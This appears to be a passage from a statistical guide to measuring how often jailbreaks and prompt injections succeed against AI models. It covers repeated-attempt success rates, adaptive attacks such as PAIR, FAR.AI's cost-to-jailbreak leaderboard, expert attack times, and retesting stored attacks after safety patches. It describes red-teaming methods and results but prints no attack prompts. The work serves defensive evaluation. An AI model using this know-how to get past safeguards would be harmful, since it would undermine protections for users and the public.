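The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates from an earlier Gray Swan benchmark of 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt had the same chance of success, the rate would be 38.2% at ten attempts, close to the reported figure, but 99.2% at 100, far above it. VentureBeat reports a similar gap for Claude Opus 4.6 in a test with a graphical interface and no safeguards. The rate was 17.8% at one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th, whereas an equal chance on every attempt would have raised it to almost 100%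 by the 40th.

A difference between two targets can also shrink as k grows. In the browser test from Anthropic's Opus 5 system card, with reasoning on and no safeguards, single attempts succeeded four times as often against Opus 5 as against Sonnet 5. But within ten attempts, attackers had succeeded in 8.5% of scenarios against Opus 5 and 7.0% against Sonnet 5.

### Estimating ASR@k from recorded attempts

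Suppose a tester has recorded n attempts on a goal, of which c succeeded, and wants the probability of at least one success in k attempts, where k is no larger than n. An unbiased estimator is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the n attempts, and C(n − c, k) is the number of those choices that contain only failures. The estimator is therefore the share of all sets of k attempts that include at least one success. Each set is a valid sample of k attempts, so the estimator is right on average. The tester computes it for each goal and averages the results. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces the estimator to a 2021 paper by Mark Chen and colleagues on models that write code.

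With one success in 20 attempts and k = 10, half of the possible sets of 10 attempts contain the success, so the estimate is 50%. Putting the observed rate of 5% into 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ gives 40.1%. This shortcut is too low on average. If the true p is 5%, the probability of at least one success in ten attempts is 40.1%, but the shortcut averages 28.3% over repeated tests of ten attempts each.

The unbiased estimator works only when k is no larger than the number of recorded attempts per goal, so ten runs per goal can give ASR@10 but not ASR@100. It also assumes that the order of the attempts doesn't matter, which is false when an attacker revises the attack after each failure. It doesn't remove the clustering of attempts by goal either, so a confidence interval for ASR@k should come from a cluster bootstrap that resamples whole goals.

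### Predicting ASR@k from fewer attempts

To predict ASR@k for a k larger than n, a tester needs a model of how p varies between goals. Feng and colleagues use the beta distribution, as in the hierarchical model for the 720 failed attempts. Its two parameters, α and β, give an average success probability of α/(α + β). Averaging (1 − p)ᵏ over this distribution gives the share of goals that survive k attempts, and subtracting it from one gives

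ASR@k = 1 − [Γ(α + β) · Γ(β + k)] / [Γ(β) · Γ(α + β + k)]

The gamma function Γ extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. For large k, the formula is close to

ASR@k ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] · k^(−α)

The share of surviving goals therefore shrinks in proportion to k^(−α). If α is 1, making ten times as many attempts cuts that share to a tenth of its original size. If α is 0.15, about the lowest value that Feng and colleagues found, it cuts the share only to 71% of its original size, because many goals have a p very close to zero. Feng and colleagues write in one passage that risk grows quickly when α is small, but this contradicts their formula.

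They fit the model by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the α and β that make the observed successes most probable. With cᵢ successes in n attempts on goal i, and K goals, the quantity to maximise is

Σ log B(cᵢ + α, n − cᵢ + β) − K · log B(α, β)

where the sum runs over the goals and B(a, b) = Γ(a)Γ(b)/Γ(a + b). Fitting a beta curve to the observed rates cᵢ/n would be simpler, but it would treat no successes in ten attempts as proof that p is zero. The likelihood allows for goals that are vulnerable and simply did not fail the test in ten tries.

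Their preferred prediction then starts from the measured ASR@n and uses only α from the fit:

ASR@k ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) · (n/k)^α

For example, if 40% of goals survive 100 attempts and α is 0.37, about 17% should survive 1,000, so the predicted ASR@1000 is 83%.

To test the method, Feng and colleagues made 10,000 attempts on each of 159 harmful requests, for every combination of three attacks, two target models and two judges. From these they drew 100 attempts per request, predicted ASR@1000 and compared it with the rate in the full data. The method's errors over the 12 combinations average 1.66 percentage points, although the paper's introduction gives 1.25. Its largest error was about six points, when it predicted 82.5% and the true rate was 88.6%. Putting each request's observed rate into 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ gave a mean error of 12.04 points.

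The full data also show that, against GPT-4.1-mini, the attack with the lower one-attempt success rate had overtaken the other by the 15th attempt. After 1,000 attempts, it had succeeded on 92.6% of requests, compared with 75.2% for the other. Defenders who expect persistent attackers would therefore prioritise the wrong attack if they ranked the two by ASR@1.

Ten attempts per request can be enough to predict ASR@k for a modest k. In one combination, Feng and colleagues used ten to predict an ASR@50 of 93.1%, and the true rate was 93.3%. They also compared ways of dividing about 800 attempts among requests. Ten attempts on each of 80 requests gave a mean error of 2.98 points, compared with 3.46 for 20 attempts on each of 40 requests and 3.42 for five on each of 159. The differences are small, but they suggest that it is better to avoid using very few requests or very few attempts per request.

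These results are encouraging mainly for weak targets, because the true ASR@1000 was at least 72% in every combination. They don't yet show that the method can predict rare successes on a well-defended system. Feng and colleagues also checked most predictions on the same requests they had used for fitting, which leaves out the uncertainty about new goals. Nine of the 12 predictions were too low and two were too high. Underestimates are the more dangerous error in a safety test because they make a system look safer than it is.

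The beta distribution is an assumption. It passed Feng and colleagues' checks in nine of the 12 combinations, and they suspect it failed in the other three because too many goals had a p near 0 or 1. It also implies that every goal will succeed given enough attempts, so predicted ASR@k approaches 100% as k grows. Feng and colleagues describe an extension in which a fraction π of goals never succeeds, so predicted ASR@k levels off at 1 − π.

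The Opus 4.5 figures suggest that this extension can matter. A beta distribution fitted to the rates at one and ten attempts predicts about 85% at 100, well above the reported 63%. A model in which 37% of goals are immune and each attempt on the others has a 7.5% chance of success predicts 4.7%, 34.0% and 63.0% at one, ten and 100 attempts, almost exactly the reported rates. At 1,000 attempts, the beta model predicts nearly 99%, while the model with immune goals still predicts 63%. Data from ten attempts per goal would barely help distinguish an immune goal from one with a very small p.

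### Attackers who learn from failure

The beta-binomial model assumes that p stays the same for every attempt on a goal. This assumption suits a best-of-N attack, in which a program repeats one random procedure N times, but not a person who reads each refusal and tries something better. Feng and colleagues don't discuss such attackers among the limitations of their method.

Testers can check one consequence of this assumption. If p is fixed for each goal, the easy goals are reached first and the remaining ones are harder on average, so the success rate among unreached goals must fall or stay level from one attempt to the next. Under the beta model, this rate is α/(α + β + j) after j failures. The rate can rise if the attacker learns from earlier attempts.

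Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, tested PAIR, an automated attack that revises its request after each failed round. On 100 requests to the open model Mistral-7B, the strongest of three templates succeeded on 24% with one round, 47% with two and 69% with three. Independent attempts with an average success rate of 24% would have succeeded on at most 42% of requests in two rounds and 56% in three. Among requests that had not yet succeeded, the success rate rose from 24% in the first round to 30% in the second and 42% in the third.

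With only 100 requests, some of this could be chance. The same template on a smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, gave 35%, 40% and 36%. But in five of the six combinations of template and model, the second round had a higher success rate on the remaining requests than the first round had on all of them. This would rarely happen if each request had a fixed chance of success. A beta-binomial model fitted to the first round would have underestimated this attack's success.

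If an attacker learns from earlier queries, the tester can treat a whole campaign as one attempt. Several attackers each start from scratch on the same goal with the same query budget, and p is the probability that one campaign succeeds. The campaigns can then be independent even though the queries within them are not. Running several full campaigns takes a lot of resources, and the results don't show how likely a campaign with a larger budget is to succeed.

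### The Gray Swan figures for Claude Opus 5

The system card for Claude Opus 5, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), reports results on a newer Gray Swan benchmark of indirect prompt injection. The attack success rate against Opus 5 was 0.2% with one attempt and 2.0% within 15. The corresponding rates were 0.5% and 5.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and 3.1% and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

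All three rates at 15 attempts are lower than they would be if the success probabilities were equal. Fitting a beta-binomial model to each pair of rates gives very different predictions for 100 attempts.

| Target | One attempt, reported | 15 attempts, reported | 15 attempts, equal p | 100 attempts, equal p | 100 attempts, beta-binomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% | 18% | 5% |
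| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% | 39% | 16% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 37.6% | 96% | 38% |

How much safer Opus 5 looks than Sol depends on k, the number of attempts. Sol's attack success rate is about 15 times Opus 5's at one attempt and ten times at 15 attempts. If the fitted curves are right, it is about seven times Opus 5's at 100 attempts.

Rounding strongly affects the prediction for Opus 5. A published rate of 0.2% could be anything from 0.15% to 0.25%. If it is 0.15%, and every goal has the same probability of success, the rate at 15 attempts would be 2.2%, close to the reported 2.0%. The fitted probabilities are then nearly equal across goals, and the model predicts 8.5% at 100 attempts. If the rate is 0.25%, equal probabilities would give 3.7% at 15 attempts, so the successes must be concentrated in fewer goals, and the prediction for 100 attempts falls to 4.5%. Allowing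 for rounding in the 2.0% as well widens the range of predictions to between 4.3% and 9.3%. This range doesn't include sampling error or the possibility that the beta distribution is wrong, as it appears to be for Opus 4.5. Publishing counts would remove the rounding problem.

The meaning of these predictions also depends on what counts as an attempt. According to the Japanese news site TechFeed, the benchmark has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. If an attempt is a rerun of one attack, 2.0% means that about 23 of the 1,130 attacks worked at least once in 15 runs. The 100-attempt figure is then a prediction of how many of the same attacks would work at least once in 100 runs.

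If each attempt is instead a different attack on the same scenario, each scenario has only about 40 attacks on average, and 100 attempts would use up the collection. One scenario is 3.6% of the 28, so a rate of 2.0% could not be the share of scenarios with a success, but it could be an average of fractional estimates from the unbiased estimator. Under either reading, the 5% prediction applies to attacks like those in the collection, not to new ones that an attacker writes after studying Opus 5.

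Many developers don't publish enough for even this rough calculation. VentureBeat compared safety documents and found attack success rates for several attempt counts for Anthropic's Opus 4.8, a single score for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and no multi-attempt results from Google or Meta. A one-attempt rate gives only an upper bound on ASR@k, and for Opus 5 at 100 attempts that bound is more than three times the fitted prediction.

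### Reporting more than one attack setting

Many attacks have settings the tester must choose, such as a template or the number of examples to include. Maple and colleagues argue that testers should report results for every setting they tried, along with three summaries. The best rate is the success rate of the strongest single setting. The mean rate is the average success rate over all settings. Union coverage is the share of requests on which at least one setting succeeded.

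These summaries can differ widely. For PAIR on Mistral-7B, with three templates and up to three rounds, the best rate was 69%, the mean 39.7% and the union 88%. Maple and colleagues also tested another attack with 36 settings on three small open models. On Llama-3.1-8B, the best rate was 17%, the mean 2.7% and the union 43%. On Mistral-7B, the best rate was 81%, the mean was 15.9%, and each of the 100 requests succeeded under at least one setting.

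For the best rate, the attacker picks one setting and uses it for every request, whereas for the union, the attacker can use a different setting for each request and keep whichever works. Chouldechova and colleagues found that researchers had used the label "Top-1" for both quantities, so even a named metric may need a definition.

The gap between the union of all 36 settings and the best single setting partly repeats the problem with the 392 responses. Maple and colleagues generated one response per request under each setting, so the union is based on 36 attempts per request and the best setting's rate on one. They attribute the gap to different settings succeeding on different requests. Some of it could come from resampling alone, because 36 runs of the strongest setting would probably also succeed on more than 17% of requests on Llama. Comparing the union with 36 runs of that setting would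 show how much the variety of settings adds.

The best rate is also biased somewhat upward if the tester used the same requests to choose the setting and measure its success, because the setting with the highest rate may have been partly lucky. Testers can avoid this by choosing the setting on one set of requests and measuring its rate on another.

The mean depends on which settings the tester includes. On Mistral-7B, 15 of the 36 settings never worked. Dropping three of one parameter's six values would remove those 15 settings and three weak ones, raising the mean from 15.9% to 28.1% without any change to the attack or the model. A mean over settings is useful only if the settings and their weights reflect what an attacker would plausibly try. The best rate and the union would change much less, although adding settings can raise the union but never lower it.

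## The cost of a first success on the FAR.AI leaderboard

ASR@k fixes the number of attempts and counts the goals an attacker reaches. A tester can also measure how much an attacker spends before the first success. In July 2026, FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, California, published a leaderboard that ranks AI models by this cost. It put the cost of breaking Grok 4.5 at about $58 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at about $278. The same search did not break Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI gave their cost as more than $14,200. The $58 and $278 are simple averages, but the $14,200 comes from a model of a hypothetical attacker and is hard to reconcile with FAR.AI's own formula.

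### What FAR.AI tested

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes a toolkit of 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, that can be combined into more than 100 million different attacks. The team drew 1,000 attacks at random, and one experienced tester put together another 500 by hand. All the attacks were static, meaning they did not adapt to the target's responses.

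The test had 72 goals in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. An attack counts as a universal jailbreak if it succeeds on at least 75% of the goals (54 of 72) in any one domain. To save money, Timm and colleagues first ran each attack on eight goals per domain. Attacks that succeeded on at least four went on to 24 other goals, and those that succeeded on at least half of these went on to all 72. The first screen probably missed few universal jailbreaks, since an attack that works on three-quarters of goals has about a 3% chance of failing it.

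| Target | Random attacks | Expert attacks | Published cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 of 1,000 (6.3%) | 385 of 500 (77.0%) | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 of 1,000 (1.8%) | 231 of 500 (46.2%) | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 500 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 500 | over $14,200 |

FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), says that the four models faced the same attacks under the same conditions, which is only roughly true. FAR.AI tested Gemini two weeks before the others and with a much lower limit on response length. It also screened Fable and Sol at a medium reasoning level, which should have made them easier to break. These differences could not plausibly explain the difference between 231 universal jailbreaks and none.

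### Survival analysis for attack searches

Survival analysis deals with the time until an event, such as a patient's relapse. In an attack test, the event is the first success, and "time" can be any running total of effort, such as attempts, dollars or hours of expert work. The choice of scale matters because if a provider halves its prices, the dollar cost of a first success halves too, even though the defence hasn't changed.

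Some searches stop before they succeed, usually because the budget runs out. The cost of a first success is then censored, meaning the tester knows only that it exceeds the amount spent. Leaving these searches out, or counting them as successes at the point where they stopped, makes the target look weaker than it is.

Let T be the spending at the first success. The survival function S(t) is the probability that T exceeds t. The hazard h(t) is the rate of first successes per dollar at spending t, among searches that have not yet succeeded. The two are linked by

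S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(u) du)

The Kaplan-Meier curve estimates S(t) without assuming any shape for the hazard. At each spending level tᵢ where a search succeeds, let nᵢ be the number of searches still running just before it and dᵢ the number that succeed there. Then

Ŝ(t) = product of (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ) over all tᵢ ≤ t

Suppose six testers search separately. Three succeed after spending $100, $250 and $600, and three give up at $200, $400 and $1,000. The curve falls to 5/6, or 83%, at $100. Four searches are still running just before $250, so the curve falls to 5/6 × 3/4 = 62.5% at that point. Two are still running just before $600, so it halves to 31%. The estimated median cost is therefore $600, where the curve first drops below 50%.

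The curve is reliable only if searches stop for reasons unrelated to how close they were to success. When testers give up on searches that are making little progress, the remaining searches are the more promising ones, so the target looks too weak. The target looks too strong if the provider bans accounts that come close to succeeding.

A Kaplan-Meier curve also needs several searches, and FAR.AI ran one long random search per model. A single search can still give an estimate of the average cost if the hazard is a constant, λ. In that case S(t) = e^(−λt), and the expected cost of a success is 1/λ. With d successes over a total spend of C, the likelihood is proportional to λᵈe^(−λC), which is highest at λ = d/C. The estimated cost per success is therefore C/d, where C includes the money spent on failures. The six testers spent $2,550 for three successes, or $850 per success. The three successful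 searches alone cost an average of $317.

Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* recommends the same calculation for tests of what AI models can do in cyberattacks. In one of the company's challenges, a model succeeded in 4.16% of runs. The successful runs cost $7.15 on average, but the average over all runs was $40.18, so each success cost about $965, including the failed runs.

A constant hazard is a good assumption for FAR.AI's random search because every new attack is a fresh draw from the same pool. On average, an attacker would have to test about 16 attacks to find a universal jailbreak for Grok and 56 for Gemini. Timm and colleagues calculated the costs of $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini by dividing their spending by the number of universal jailbreaks they found, so the random search must have cost about $3,650 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini. If we treat the number of jailbreaks found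 as Poisson, the usual model for events at a constant rate, the 95% intervals for the cost per jailbreak are about $45 to $75 for Grok and $176 to $469 for Gemini.

Those intervals are for the average cost, and the costs of individual searches vary much more. If the average for Gemini is $278, half of all searches succeed for $193 or less, while one in twenty costs more than $833.

The cost per universal jailbreak was 4.8 times as high on Gemini as on Grok, partly because universal jailbreaks were 3.5 times as common on Grok and partly because testing an attack cost more on Gemini. Irregular suggests publishing token counts (tokens are the units of text that providers charge for) next to dollar costs, since prices change. FAR.AI's costs assume that the attacker already has its toolkit.

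The $58 figure is the average cost of a jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain. The announcement overstates this by saying that $58 was enough to develop an attack that extracted harmful information from Grok in every domain. None of the random or expert attacks was universal in biology on Grok 4.5.

### Where the $14,200 came from

When a search finds nothing, C/d is infinite, but the rule of three, applied to dollars instead of attempts, still gives a lower bound on the expected cost. At 95% confidence, the bound is C/2.996, or about a third of the spend. If FAR.AI's $5,000 search on Gemini had found nothing, the bound would have been about $1,670.

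Such a bound depends on the tester's budget as well as the target. If the tester spends twice as much without a success, the bound doubles. Irregular makes a similar point about unsolved challenges, that giving up after $2 means much less than giving up after $10,000.

Twelve of the 20 combinations of model and domain on FAR.AI's leaderboard had no universal jailbreak, including biology for Grok and Gemini, and Timm and colleagues give all twelve the same bound of $14,200. That bound is not a third of what FAR.AI spent, which would require spending about $42,500 on each combination. The whole random search on Grok, over all five domains, cost about $3,650, and a third of that is $1,220.

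The figure comes from a calculation in the paper's appendix. It describes an attacker who screens each attack with eight attempts, then runs the ones that pass on a larger sample, for a total of 103 attempts each. The expected cost is

(cost per attempt) × (expected attempts per attack) × (N/W) × R

N is the number of attacks in the pool. W is the sum of each attack's probability of passing both tests, so it is roughly the number of universal jailbreaks in the pool. R raises the cost if the successful attacks are near-copies of one another. When there are no universal jailbreaks, W is close to zero and the cost would be infinite, so Timm and colleagues set W to 2.996. The resulting bound is about a third of the modelled cost of testing the whole pool.

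That explains how the bound was calculated but not its value. The formula uses each model's own cost per attempt, so the bound should differ between models. For Grok, the first screen alone made 40,000 attempts, so each cost at most nine cents. Even with 103 attempts on each of 1,000 attacks, the bound for Grok would be only about $3,100.

The appendix gives the same $14,200 bound for an attacker who skips the screen and runs every attack 103 times. If almost no attack passes the screen, screening should cut the attempts per attack from 103 to about eight. If $14,200 is correct without the screen, the bound with it would be about $1,100. Timm and colleagues don't explain why they give the same figure for both attackers.

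They also overstate the bound when they write that they are 95% confident an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200. The bound is on the average cost. Even if the average were exactly $14,200, half of all attackers would succeed for about $9,800 or less, and one in twenty for about $730 or less.

FAR.AI compares this modelled bound with the simple average of $58 when it claims that costs differ by more than a hundredfold. Grok's median modelled cost over the five domains is $164, which makes the gap about 87-fold. If the bound were $1,100, the gap would be about sevenfold.

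The ranking doesn't depend on any of these dollar figures. None of 1,000 random attacks was a universal jailbreak for Fable or Sol, which puts the 95% upper bound on the share of such attacks at 0.30%. An attacker choosing at random from this toolkit should therefore expect to test at least 334 attacks on either model to find one. If either model's true rate were 1.8%, like Gemini's, finding none in 1,000 attacks would be almost impossible.

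This bound applies only to random search with static attacks. FAR.AI also found no universal jailbreak on GPT-5.5, but according to The Decoder, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) developed one against that model's cyber safeguards in six hours. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that researchers consistently find ways around developers' safeguards. Gleave runs FAR.AI and co-wrote the leaderboard paper.

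### Random and expert attacks

Timm and colleagues rightly report the random and expert attacks separately. Across both types, 249 of the 1,500 attacks on Gemini were universal jailbreaks, or 16.6%. That figure averages a 1.8% success rate for random attacks and 46.2% for expert attacks, and the random attacks count twice as much only because FAR.AI ran twice as many. With 500 random and 1,000 expert attacks, the same success rates would average 31.4%. A tester who changed the mix this way between two tests would conclude that an unchanged model had become almost twice as vulnerable.

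The mix of random and expert attacks also affects comparisons between models. Grok's rate is 3.5 times Gemini's for random attacks, 1.7 times for expert attacks and 1.8 times for the two combined.

Survey statisticians call such groups strata. To estimate an overall rate, they weight each stratum by its share of the population, whatever its share of the sample. With weight Wₕ, observed rate p̂ₕ and sample size nₕ in stratum h, the estimate and its standard error are

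p̂ = Σ Wₕp̂ₕ and SE = √(Σ Wₕ² p̂ₕ(1 − p̂ₕ)/nₕ)

If experts wrote one in ten of the attacks on Gemini, the overall attack success rate would be 0.9 × 1.8% + 0.1 × 46.2% = 6.2%, with a standard error of 0.4 points. If they wrote one in a hundred, it would be 2.2%. Nobody knows the real share, so separate rates for expert and other attacks are more useful than any combined rate.

Each rate still depends on how FAR.AI chose the attacks. It spread the random attacks evenly over 23 core strategies, so a strategy with few possible variations counts as much as one with millions. The expert attacks all came from one person, so the binomial interval for Gemini's expert rate, 42% to 51%, does not account for differences between experts.

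The sampling mix also distorts the published error rate of FAR.AI's automated judge. Staff checked 600 responses by hand and found that the judge missed 23.6% of the real successes. But for Gemini and Grok 4.3, an earlier version of Grok, they deliberately picked about equal numbers of responses that the judge had accepted and rejected. Of the 206 rejected responses, 58 (28%) were real successes. If the judge accepted only 10% of all responses, and the shares of real successes among accepted and rejected responses stayed the same, it would have missed 72% of the successes.

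The counts for Grok and Gemini are therefore probably too low. Missed successes are less likely to explain the zeros, because the staff found no real successes in a random sample of 200 responses from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, the older models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Updates during a search

FAR.AI tested each model within a single week, so the defences were less likely to change during the search, though they still could have. OpenAI says it reproduces and mitigates reported jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, then tests again, while the model is in public use. Such an update changes the hazard, so an average over the whole search would not describe either version.

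Splitting the record at the update fixes this. For the old version, a search still in progress at the update is censored at the amount spent by then. For the new version, only spending after the update counts. If d₁ and C₁ are the successes and spending before the update, and d₂ and C₂ are those after it, the hazard is d₁/C₁ for the old version and d₂/C₂ for the new one.

Suppose a tester spends $6,000 and the provider updates the defence after the first $2,000. The tester finds four jailbreaks before the update and one after it. The average cost per jailbreak is $1,200 overall, but $500 for the old version and $4,000 for the new one. If the update had made no difference, each jailbreak would have had a one-in-three chance of coming before it, because a third of the money was spent by then. The probability that at least four of the five would come before the update is then 4.5%, so the result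 is suggestive but not strong evidence that the update worked.

Splitting the record assumes the search stays the same. A tester who has learned from the first $2,000 of searching may search better afterwards, or may already have used up the best ideas. New searches by testers who have not attacked the old version avoid both problems.

Readers also need to know the date of any update. The Decoder reports that OpenAI changed GPT-5.5's safeguards several times after AISI's six-hour jailbreak, but that a configuration problem prevented AISI from verifying the final version. The six-hour figure therefore applies only to the safeguards before those changes. For the final version, C₂ is zero and there is no estimate.

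### Expert hours at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares how long experts took to break the safeguards of two leading systems released six months apart. On the first, an expert took ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known attack that worked across biological misuse requests. On the second, developing a new attack that did the same took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long.

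However, each system was searched only once. If the hazard is constant, a single success after time t gives a 95% interval of 0.27t to 39.5t for the expected time to a first success. That is about three minutes to 6.6 hours for the first system and 1.9 to about 280 hours for the second. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two expected times is 1.1 to about 1,640. The second system was probably harder to break, but how much harder is very uncertain.

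Even that conclusion relies on a constant hazard, which is doubtful for a human expert. AISI also chose this pair from the more than 30 systems it has studied to illustrate progress, and the difference between a pair chosen this way tends to be larger than is typical.

The two times don't measure quite the same thing either. The ten minutes exclude the work others had put into the public attack, while the seven hours include developing a new one. Once somebody publishes the new attack, the next person may need only minutes. However, Davies (2025) says in *State of Jailbreaks* that his team at AISI has developed more sophisticated attacks as defences improved, so the team's earlier methods might have needed longer than seven hours.

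Davies calls time to attack "a pretty rough metric". He reports that breaking one model took about five hours for biological misuse requests and ten minutes for other harmful requests. Because the type of request made a 30-fold difference within one model, attack times for different versions are comparable only if the type of request stays the same, as it did in AISI's pair.

More searches per version would make the interval for the ratio much narrower. With ten successes on each system and the same 42-fold difference, it would run from about 17 to 103. At seven hours each, the ten successes on the stronger system would take about 70 hours of expert time, plus any hours spent on failed searches.

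## Retesting the same attacks after a safety patch

A tester can store attacks that worked and run them again after the provider changes the defences. If fewer succeed the second time, the change may have helped, but the rate can also fall because some of the stored attacks first succeeded by chance, or because a different judge scored the second run.

Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) described an early retest in *JailbreakBench*. They built a public archive of jailbreak prompts and the models' responses. For the GCG attack, they optimised one prompt for each of 100 harmful requests on an open model, Vicuna, and sent the prompts to two OpenAI models. The success rate was 47% on GPT-3.5 and 4% on GPT-4. In June 2024, after the archive's release, GCG's success rate on the GPT models was only about 5%. They thought safety patches were the likely reason.

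GPT-4's attack success rate started at 4%, so the fall must have happened on GPT-3.5. Chance can't explain a drop from 47 successes in 100 to about five. Selecting attacks that had succeeded by luck is also a poor explanation, because the 47% covers all 100 prompts, including those that failed, and the models ran at temperature zero. OpenAI probably changed something, apparently without renaming the model.

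It is less clear what the change achieved, because Chao and colleagues had sent their prompts to leading AI companies before publishing them. OpenAI could have blocked those particular prompts, and new ones from the same method might still have worked. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) proposes a way to test for this. When a red team finds a jailbreak, the developer writes variations of it and gives them to different members of the team, who attack with those instead of the original.

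A retest should also include the stored attacks that failed on the old version. If testers rerun only the successes, the rate can't rise, even when an update has made the model more vulnerable. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that two families of attack had a success rate of 2.72% on Claude Fable 5 and 8.19% on its successor, Fable 5.1. That study mostly used attacks that adapt to each model, so it was not a retest of stored prompts, but it shows that a newer version can be easier to attack.

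### A retest with a comparison group

*What Victims Take Away* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) uses a more informative design. It analyses Tensor Trust, an online game in which each player protects a virtual bank account with written instructions to a language model and tries to break into other accounts by submitting text. Players could read every attack against their own account and then rewrite their defence. The data cover June 2023 to February 2024, and the models were GPT-3.5, Claude Instant and PaLM 2, so the rates don't apply to current systems.

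Chen and colleagues grouped near-identical attack texts into families and called a family's first successful hijack of a player's account a breach. When a player changed the defence within a week of a breach, the researchers compared the family's success rate against that player between the breach and the change with its rate after the change. They calculated the family's success rate against all other players over the same two periods. If attackers had improved, or if a company had updated one of the models, the rate against other players should have changed too.

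| Attacks | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Same family, breached player, all breaches | 52% of 913 | 22% of 9,907 |
| Same family, other players | 25% | 26% |
| Exact breaching text, breached player | 86% | 36% |
| Same family, breached player, 218 breaches with attacks in both periods | 54% | 24% |
| Same family, other players, same 218 breaches | 30% | 28% |

The first three rows mix different breaches, because many players had attacks in only one of the periods. The last two rows avoid this. Subtracting the change for other players from the change for the breached players gives the difference-in-differences:

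(24% − 54%) − (28% − 30%) = −28 points

Chen and colleagues' own estimate is −24.5 points. It uses the 203 breaches in which the family attacked both the breached player and other players in both periods, and gives more weight to breaches with more precise data. Resampling whole families gives a 95% interval of −36.2 to −13.3 points. Five families account for 45% of the weight, but the estimate stays between −29.5 and −22.1 points when any one of them is left out.

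When Chen and colleagues counted only the exact breaching text, the estimated change was −47.4 points. With a looser definition of a family, it was −16.5. The exact text lost more points largely because it started higher. In the pooled data, its rate fell from 86% to 36% and the whole family's fell from 52% to 22%, so both ended at about 42% of their earlier rates. The difference in points therefore doesn't show that players mainly blocked the text they had seen while variations got through.

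The players chose when to change their defences, which weakens the comparison. Someone who rewrites a defence after three successful attacks in a row may be reacting partly to bad luck. In that case, the measured attack success rate before the change is too high, and the change looks more effective than it was.

### Regression to the mean

Suppose an attack has a 30% chance of success. A tester tries it once, it works, and the tester records a 100% success rate. Over repeated retests, it succeeds about 30% of the time, so it appears to have become much less effective even though nobody has changed the target. This is regression to the mean. An extreme result is usually partly luck, so cases selected for one tend to score closer to the average the next time they are tested.

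The expected size of the fall depends on how much attacks differ. Let μ be the average success probability of all the attacks tried and ρ the correlation between two attempts with the same attack, as in the analysis of the 720 attempts on Claude Code. If attack i succeeds with probability pᵢ, then pᵢ is also its chance of being stored after one try. Stronger attacks are therefore overrepresented among the stored ones, whose average success probability is

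E(p²) / E(p) = μ + Var(p)/μ = μ + ρ(1 − μ)

If ρ is 0, the stored attacks fall all the way back to μ, and if ρ is 1, they keep working every time.

In the browser test from Anthropic's Opus 5 system card, ρ was about 0.6 for Opus 5, so if one attempt in a scenario had succeeded, another attempt in the same scenario would succeed about 62% of the time. For Sonnet 5, with a ρ of about 0.07, the figure is 8%. A tester who saved attacks that had succeeded once against Sonnet 5 and reran them could therefore report a fall in success rate from 100% to 8% without any patch.

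Something similar happened in Tensor Trust, where breaches have a 100% success rate by definition. Later attacks from the same family succeeded 55% of the time when players had not changed their defence. Part of that fall must be regression to the mean, and part probably came from differences between texts in a family. Repeating the exact text removes the second cause, and those attacks succeeded 86% of the time before players changed their defences and 36% afterwards. Someone who compared the original breaches only with attacks made after the change would credit the new defences with the whole 64-point fall, including the 14 points that came before them.

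The remedy is to rerun the selected attacks on both the old and new versions, during the same period and in random order. The tester leaves the results used to select the attacks out of the comparison, so any luck in the selection doesn't affect it.

Outside testers often lose access to the old version as soon as the provider updates it. They can prepare by running each attack several more times right after finding it and using only those extra runs as the baseline. This removes regression to the mean from the comparison, but not the effect of anything else that changes before the retest. Providers can keep the old version available for testing, so they have less excuse for not rerunning the attacks on it when they retest.

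### Pairing the results by attack

Since the same attacks run on both versions, the tester can compare the results attack by attack. Suppose each of 50 stored attacks runs once on each version:

| | Succeeds on new version | Fails on new version | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds on old version | 5 | 12 | 17 |
| Fails on old version | 3 | 30 | 33 |
| Total | 8 | 42 | 50 |

The attack success rate falls from 34% to 16%. McNemar's test asks whether chance could produce this fall, using only the 15 attacks whose results differ, which statisticians call discordant pairs. If the patch made no difference, each discordant pair would be equally likely to favour either version, like a coin toss. The exact two-sided p-value is twice the probability of three or fewer heads in 15 tosses:

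p = 2 × [C(15,0) + C(15,1) + C(15,2) + C(15,3)] / 2¹⁵ = 2 × 576 / 32,768 = 0.035

Fisher's exact test, which ignores the pairing and compares 17 of 50 with 8 of 50, gives p = 0.063. Pairing helps because it removes differences in strength between attacks from the comparison.

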